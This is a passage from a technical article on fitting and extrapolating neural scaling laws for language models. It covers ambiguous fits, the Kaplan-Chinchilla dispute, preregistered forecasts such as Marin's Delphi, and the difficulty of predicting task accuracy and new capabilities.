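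Unequal exponents can't explain much of this gap, since the fitted α and β for Llama 3 differ by only about 3%. The cause appears to be the choice of runs. When Czech and colleagues removed points far from the centre of each valley and dropped budgets whose curves were too flat to locate a minimum, the two approaches almost agreed. On the Chinchilla data, similar filtering reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%. These figures assume that Approach 3 is correct, and no one has trained the alternative models to check.

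Czech and colleagues also made the search in Approach 3 easier. Once α and β are fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives their best values and the search only has to cover the two exponents. 1,024 starting points then allow 32 values for each exponent, compared with four values for each constant in a search over all five.

They tested the methods on simulated noisy data with very unequal exponents and badly centred runs. The largest error in the allocation exponent was 716% for Approach 2, 44% for the standard version of Approach 3 and 34% for the two-dimensional search. The new method minimizes squared errors in the loss itself, so it doesn't directly apply to the Huber penalty on log loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, report anecdotally that the log version extrapolates better.

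### Nearly equal fits with different forecasts

A better search algorithm solves only part of the problem, because very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four scaling ladders, including those of Chinchilla and Llama 3. A scaling ladder is a set of runs of increasing size made with one recipe, and these had 81 to 149 runs each. For each ladder, they ran Approach 3 from 3,125 starting points and recorded the lowest fitting loss. They then searched for the constants that gave the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest training budget without exceeding that fitting loss.

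The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Some of this range comes from a poor search, since the standard fits had fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum. Starting the search from a denser grid usually narrowed the range. But Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extreme curves by local search, so the full range is at least this wide.

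Mlodozeniec and Frei ruled out poor search as the cause in a synthetic example. They generated ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2% noise, from a power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33, then fitted a single power law with a floor. Two fits, both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting loss, gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the fitted range. The example was designed to be ambiguous, and the fitted curve has the wrong form for the data, so a gap this large is possible but may not be typical.

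Their claim about the lowest possible fitting loss rests on a method called branch and bound. For one variable, they rewrite the law as

L = E + G·r^s

where r = e^(-α), s = ln(x/x_min), and G is the reducible loss at the smallest fitted scale, x_min. Since s is never negative at the fitted points, raising E, G or r can never lower a prediction. Now take a box of possible constants, with a lower and an upper limit for each. The lower limits together give the lowest prediction for every run, and the upper limits give the highest. If an observed loss lies outside this interval, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Adding up the penalties for these unavoidable errors gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.

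The algorithm discards a box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation, and the bounds become tighter as the boxes shrink. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. A variant finds the highest and lowest predictions at a larger scale among all fits within that tolerance. For a law with three constants, finding each of these limits took less than a minute. Five constants and a tight tolerance required too much computation, so the ranges for the four real ladders came from local search.

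Mlodozeniec and Frei compute the envelope by keeping the observed losses fixed and finding the curves that fit them almost equally well, within a tolerance they choose themselves. The envelope therefore has no probability attached, unlike a confidence interval, which describes how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the training runs with new random seeds. It may also be too narrow. For example, with ten points and ordinary least squares, a 95% interval would include fits whose squared error is tens of per cent above the minimum, far more than the 1% allowed in the synthetic example.

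### Runs that share one token-to-parameter ratio

Some of this ambiguity comes from the choice of runs, and a developer can avoid it before training begins. Many ladders use a fixed number of tokens per parameter, k, so that D = kN. The additive law then becomes

L = E + A·N^(-α) + B·k^(-β)·N^(-β)

If α = β, the last two terms merge into (A + B·k^(-α))·N^(-α), and the runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. For example, if α and β are both 0.35 and every run has 20 tokens per parameter, A = 400 with B = 1,000 gives the same loss for every run as A = 300 with B = 1,285. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters, (B/A)^(1/α), is 14 in the first case and 64 in the second, so the two fits disagree on whether 20 is too many or too few.

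In principle, the two terms can be distinguished whenever their exponents differ, but this is hard when the difference is small. In the refitted Chinchilla law, α and β differ by 0.018, so with D = kN the ratio of the two terms changes by only 9% over a hundredfold range of model sizes. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that the condition number for A and B, which measures how strongly the fit magnifies small errors, grows as the inverse square of the difference between the exponents.

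Kricheli and colleagues tested the effect by training about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits to runs with more freely varied N and D predicted held-out models better than fits to runs restricted to 12 fixed ratios. They also devised a test of whether a planned set of ratios is wide enough. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed, including that of Hoffmann and colleagues, whose ratios ran from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failures were moderate. Runs at a single ratio can still determine how loss falls at that ratio, but not how it would behave at another.

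Weakly determined constants are especially misleading when researchers compare them across experiments. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted the additive law separately to five training optimizers, using 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, and refitted it with each run left out in turn. For AdamW, A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. Changes in A and α largely cancelled, so the predicted losses barely changed. A difference in α between two optimizers may therefore mean very little. They instead estimated the exponents once, from AdamW, and fitted only two rescaling factors for each of the other optimizers.

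### The Kaplan–Chinchilla dispute

The best-known disagreement about fitted numbers is over how fast the optimal model size grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.50. With ten times the compute, the first exponent implies a model about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many tokens, while the second implies about 3.2 times as much of each. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same long schedule in every run, instead of matching the schedule to each run's length.

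Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation in more than 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the set-up of Kaplan and colleagues, whose exponent fell from 0.88 to 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size. They then changed one aspect of the set-up after another. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.

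| Set-up | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
| Computation in the final layer included | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

The final layer turns the model's internal vectors into token probabilities. Leaving it out understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, which distorts the comparison between sizes. The warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens in the original set-up, longer than an efficient training run for a small model. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to get past it, which made the optimal model size appear to grow too quickly with the compute budget. Similarly, the large fixed batch size left small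 models with only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run made little difference, and Porian and colleagues reached an exponent of 0.497 without any decay, so Hoffmann and colleagues were largely wrong to blame the decay schedule.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives a simpler explanation, derived mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, which make up a larger share of small models. Pearce and Song rewrote the additive law without these parameters and simulated training curves for models of up to 1.58 billion parameters, the range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. The optimal model size no longer followed an exact power law, but a power law fitted over this range had an exponent of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. In a small experiment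 with five models, they obtained an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings from the same runs.

The two studies' corrections to the parameter count are more alike than their descriptions suggest. The embedding table and the final layer each hold one vector per vocabulary entry, so restoring either adds about the same number of parameters. In Pearce and Song's analysis, this correction explains nearly the whole gap, but it explains only 0.13 of the 0.34 that Porian and colleagues removed. Their evidence is stronger because their experiments were larger. Training also had some effect in Pearce and Song's models, where the exponent rose from 0.49 to 0.58 with one learning rate for all sizes.

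A longer search on the same data was enough to correct the constants in the Chinchilla fit, but it wouldn't fix any of these problems. Researchers can correct a counting error afterwards by recalculating N and C for the existing runs. They can't do the same for an overlong warm-up or an unsuitable batch size, because the small models finished with higher losses than they needed to, and even a perfect fit to those runs would give too large an exponent.

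## How far beyond the data can a fitted curve be trusted?

The most convincing test of a scaling law is a forecast registered before the large run finishes. In 2026 Marin, an open project for training language models, made such a forecast with Delphi, a suite of models with training budgets from 3×10^18 to 10^23 operations. According to the model card for the Delphi model *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest run, which had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. Making the forecast took about 300 times less compute than the run.

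Marin held most of the recipe fixed. The Delphi models share an architecture, a tokenizer, an optimizer and a mixture of web pages, code and mathematical text. In every run the learning rate rises over the first 10% of training and falls to zero over the last 20%. Settings that must change with scale follow rules set in advance. One rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion, which by itself cuts the rate to about a fifth at 600 billion tokens. The optimizer also keeps the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value, so there is no weight decay to tune. These rules are meant to prevent the problem that Porian and colleagues found in the older experiments, where unsuitable settings hurt the small models' performance and bent the curve.

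A second successful extrapolation comes from particle physics. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to classify jets, the sprays of particles from accelerator collisions. They fitted the additive law to 136 runs of at most 3×10^18 operations, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute.

| Parameters | Compute | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
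|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4×10^19 | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0×10^19 | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7×10^19 | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1×10^20 | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4×10^20 | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

All five errors are below 1%, but the losses are so similar that a single value of 0.772 would be within 2% of every one. A harder test is the improvement from the smallest model to the largest. The law predicted that the loss would fall by 0.0240, but it fell by 0.0276, so the law underestimated the improvement by about 13%. The five models also processed the same number of jets, about 3 billion, so only the model-size term of the law varied between them.

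The forecast stayed accurate despite some changes in the training set-up. The large runs used batches 32 times as big and went through the data about 2.8 times, while none of the small runs completed a single pass. Any floor from 0 to about 0.2 fit the small runs almost equally well. That uncertainty didn't matter at 113 times the compute, but it would at a large enough scale.

### What a small loss error means in compute

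Percentage errors in the total loss make forecasts look better than they are, because much of the loss is the floor. If R is the reducible loss, differentiating L = E + K·C^(-γ) gives

dL/d(ln C) = −γR

so a small error δ in the loss corresponds to an error of about δ/(γR) in ln C.

At a loss of 2.25 nats, with a reducible loss R of 0.2 nats and a compute exponent γ of 0.18 (close to the value implied by the refitted Chinchilla constants), a 0.2% error in the loss is 0.0045 nats. This corresponds to an error of 0.125 in ln C, or about 13% of compute. A 1% error is 0.0225 nats, which corresponds to 0.625 in ln C, or nearly a factor of two in compute. If R were only 0.1 nats, the same 1% error would correspond to a factor of three to four.

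The conversion is only as accurate as the estimate of the floor. If the floor in the example were 1.5 instead of 2.05 and γ stayed the same, R would be 0.75 and a 1% error would amount to only 18% of compute.

### Two forecasts from the same small runs

Delphi also provides evidence against relying on unchecked scaling laws. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) fitted the additive law to 81 Delphi runs, with budgets up to 3×10^20 operations, and compared its predictions with seven larger runs: three at 10^21, three at 10^22 and the one at 10^23. The average error was 0.149 nats, compared with 0.018 for the Marin team's forecast. With the values in the example above (R = 0.2), 0.018 nats would correspond to a difference of about 65% in compute, and 0.149 nats to a factor of more than 20.

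The team's average error of 0.018 is 0.6% to 0.9% of a loss between 2 and 3 nats, which is larger than the headline figure of 0.2%. If both reports refer to the same loss, the forecast for the largest run was several times more accurate than the forecasts for the other runs, and 0.2% understates the method's usual error.

Li and Liu don't explain why the additive law did so much worse. The small and large runs shared a recipe, so a change of recipe can't be the reason. Kricheli and colleagues found that many ladders cover too narrow a range of token-to-parameter ratios, but that can't be the reason either, because Delphi varied model size at each budget. One of its small runs trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter, compared with 24 for the largest run.

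That variety may have been part of the difficulty. The additive law had to fit all 81 runs, including very lopsided ones, with five constants, while the seven large runs were all meant to be compute-optimal. A law in compute alone only has to fit the best model at each budget. An incomplete search for the constants is another possible cause.

The small runs contained enough information for a better forecast. Li and Liu gave them to TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, and had it predict the additive law's errors from each run's settings. These corrections reduced the average error on the seven large runs to 0.009 nats. Without the additive law as a starting point, TabPFN's error was 0.053 nats, so the law was useful even though its own forecasts were poor.

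Even the corrected forecasts became less accurate the further they extrapolated. The error was 0.005 nats at 10^21 operations and 0.032 at 10^23. When Li and Liu held out one compute budget at a time within the range of the small runs, the error was only 0.004 nats. A developer who relied on that check would have expected about one seventh of the error found at 10^23 operations.

Marin's next large run was harder to predict. It trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Marin extrapolated its official law for the run from four smaller runs, assuming a loss floor of 1.5. On 14 checkpoints in the first 15% of training, the law's average error was 0.058 nats, or about 2.6% of the loss at the last of these checkpoints.

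Li and Liu had frozen their own forecast on 25 August 2026, using the same four runs and the first 3.84% of the large one. Its average error was 0.022 nats. TabPFN's error was 0.079 when it had only the four smaller runs, so most of the advantage came from seeing the start of the large run. A developer may therefore learn more by starting the large run and updating the forecast than by choosing a better extrapolation method. On 24 September the public log listed the run as crashed, which left the forecast of its final loss untested. The 90% interval for that forecast, 1.85 to 2.46, covers most of the reducible loss above Marin's assumed floor.

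The usual statistical intervals can be too narrow for extrapolation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, simulated data resembling the Pythia models and found that standard least-squares intervals contained the true loss less often than they should at budgets beyond the fitted range. These intervals assume that the formula is correct, which is in doubt when the curve is extrapolated.

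### Breaks beyond the largest run

All these forecasts assume that the large runs continue the trend of the small ones. Caballero and colleagues tested how early a change of trend becomes predictable by training a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. At about 415 examples, performance switches from one power law to a much steeper one.

Their broken power law could extrapolate the curve only when the fitted points included some with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the position of the break, even though each point was an average over more than 1,000 training runs. They also tried noise-free points generated from the fitted curve, and still needed points up to at least 415 examples. As in the earlier worked example with a break at 10^4, the curve shows almost no sign of a sharp break before reaching it.

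Caballero and colleagues draw three conclusions:

- If a curve has a sharp enough break, some of the fitted runs must be close to it or beyond it, and repeating the smaller runs can't remove this requirement.
- If a sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted run, no current method can predict the curve after it.
- Runs far below a sharp break are often useless for predicting the curve above it.

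They qualify the last of these themselves. In some of their examples, the extrapolation was accurate even though only one fitted point lay above the last break. One point can't determine a curve, so the points below the break must have helped.

Breaks may also explain some of the failures on the image benchmark. Caballero and colleagues suspect from the charts that the fitted data for the poorly forecast Caltech101 tasks ended near or before a break, with too few points to distinguish the break from noise.

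The same paper claims an accurate extrapolation to more than 100,000 times the largest fitted compute. The evidence is one held-out point, GPT-4's loss in bits per word on OpenAI's internal code. Caballero and colleagues took it from a chart that OpenAI had already published, so the extrapolation was not a forecast made in advance. The example shows that a language model's loss can stay predictable over five orders of magnitude, but not how often that happens. It also doesn't show that a broken power law was needed, because they report no results for simpler curves on these data.

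### From loss to task accuracy

Even an accurate loss forecast may give a poor forecast of what a model can do. A common approach is to predict the loss first and then convert it to accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(-(b₀ − b₁·loss)))

An error δ in the loss changes the predicted accuracy p by about b₁·p(1 − p)·δ. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% while the loss falls by 0.1. Then b₁ is about 44, and a loss error of 0.01 shifts the forecast by about 11 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, and by about 4 when it is near 10%.

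A more basic difficulty is that small models often fail a task almost completely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations solve between 0.5% and 2%, while the 10^23 model solves 25.9%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sigmoid directly to accuracy and compute, using models up to 10^20 operations, and its forecast for the largest model was 13 percentage points too low. Adding models up to 10^22 reduced the error only to 12 points. The same method can also forecast too high. Fitted to the two smallest models of another family, Qwen2.5, it predicted almost 100% on a mathematics competition for a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 12%.

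Marin tries to avoid this problem by forecasting a measure that improves even while accuracy stays flat. For GSM8K, that measure is the loss in bits per byte on worked solutions. Marin predicts this loss from compute, then converts it to accuracy with a sigmoid fitted to models from outside the suite. The method depends on these outside models. When Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both steps to the smaller Delphi models alone, the accuracy forecasts stayed close to zero, with errors of 16 to 24 points. They also point out that a developer training beyond the scale of every public model would have no stronger models for fitting the second step.

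Their own solution is to make the test easier for the small models. They reveal part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token the small model produces. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and additional help has roughly the same effect as additional compute. They therefore fit one sigmoid to both:

accuracy = max(F, l + (A − l)·σ(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃))

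Here σ is the standard sigmoid, H is the amount of help, l and A are its lower and upper limits, and F is the minimum accuracy. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

With hints from a stronger model, a fit to Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 operations predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. These results are retrospective and depend on repeated training runs. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only the original run at each Delphi budget, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

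Accuracy is easier to forecast when the smaller models already show a trend and the target is close. Li and Liu used records from models of up to 530 million parameters to predict the average score on ten standard benchmarks for larger models. The mean error was 0.8 points at 750 million parameters and 2.5 points at 1 billion. The predictions at 1 billion were 2.4 points too low on average, so almost all of the error was in one direction, which is a reason not to extrapolate much further.

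Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Lourie and colleagues (2025) as finding that laws fitted directly to accuracy are often unreliable, and attribute the problem to small models that score too close to chance. They describe a simple workaround, which is to fit only models that already score above chance. This can work for a familiar benchmark, but not when no affordable model can yet do the task, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

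### New recipes and new capabilities

A scaling law describes models made with a particular recipe, and a change of recipe can matter as much as a change of scale. Li and Liu examined models trained on 25 different data mixtures. Size explained 97.6% of the variation in loss across all the models, but among models of the same size, the mixture explained 99.2%. When they removed the mixture's identity from TabPFN's inputs, its average error on larger models rose from 0.018 to 0.112. Every mixture in the test had also appeared among the smaller models, so the experiment did not test predictions for new mixtures.

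Different models can also improve at different rates. Uslu and colleagues cite earlier work on jets in which the exponent for training-set size varied by classifier type, so the best type could change as the data grew. They make no forecast for a model with more physics built in, and recommend fitting and testing a separate law for each family of models.

Scaling laws are of limited use for forecasting AI progress in general. Marin's forecast is for one recipe trained with 300 times more compute, but developers also change their data, architectures and training methods from one generation to the next. If the new recipe is better, a law fitted to the old one will predict too little progress, however well it extrapolates.

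Forecasting a new and possibly dangerous capability combines most of these difficulties. If every small model scores zero, the data fit a score that stays at zero as well as one that rises sharply at the next scale. Marin's two-step method can't distinguish these cases, because it requires other models that already have the capability. Caballero and colleagues hope that broken power laws will help predict new capabilities, but by their own analysis, a sharp break far beyond the largest run can't be detected.

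Hints are more promising here, since a person can supply a worked solution. But van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried them on safety evaluations, and the measurements can be expensive. They estimate that one attempt by a leading model at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. At that price, few developers could afford to repeat the measurements enough times to tell a slight improvement at small scale from chance.
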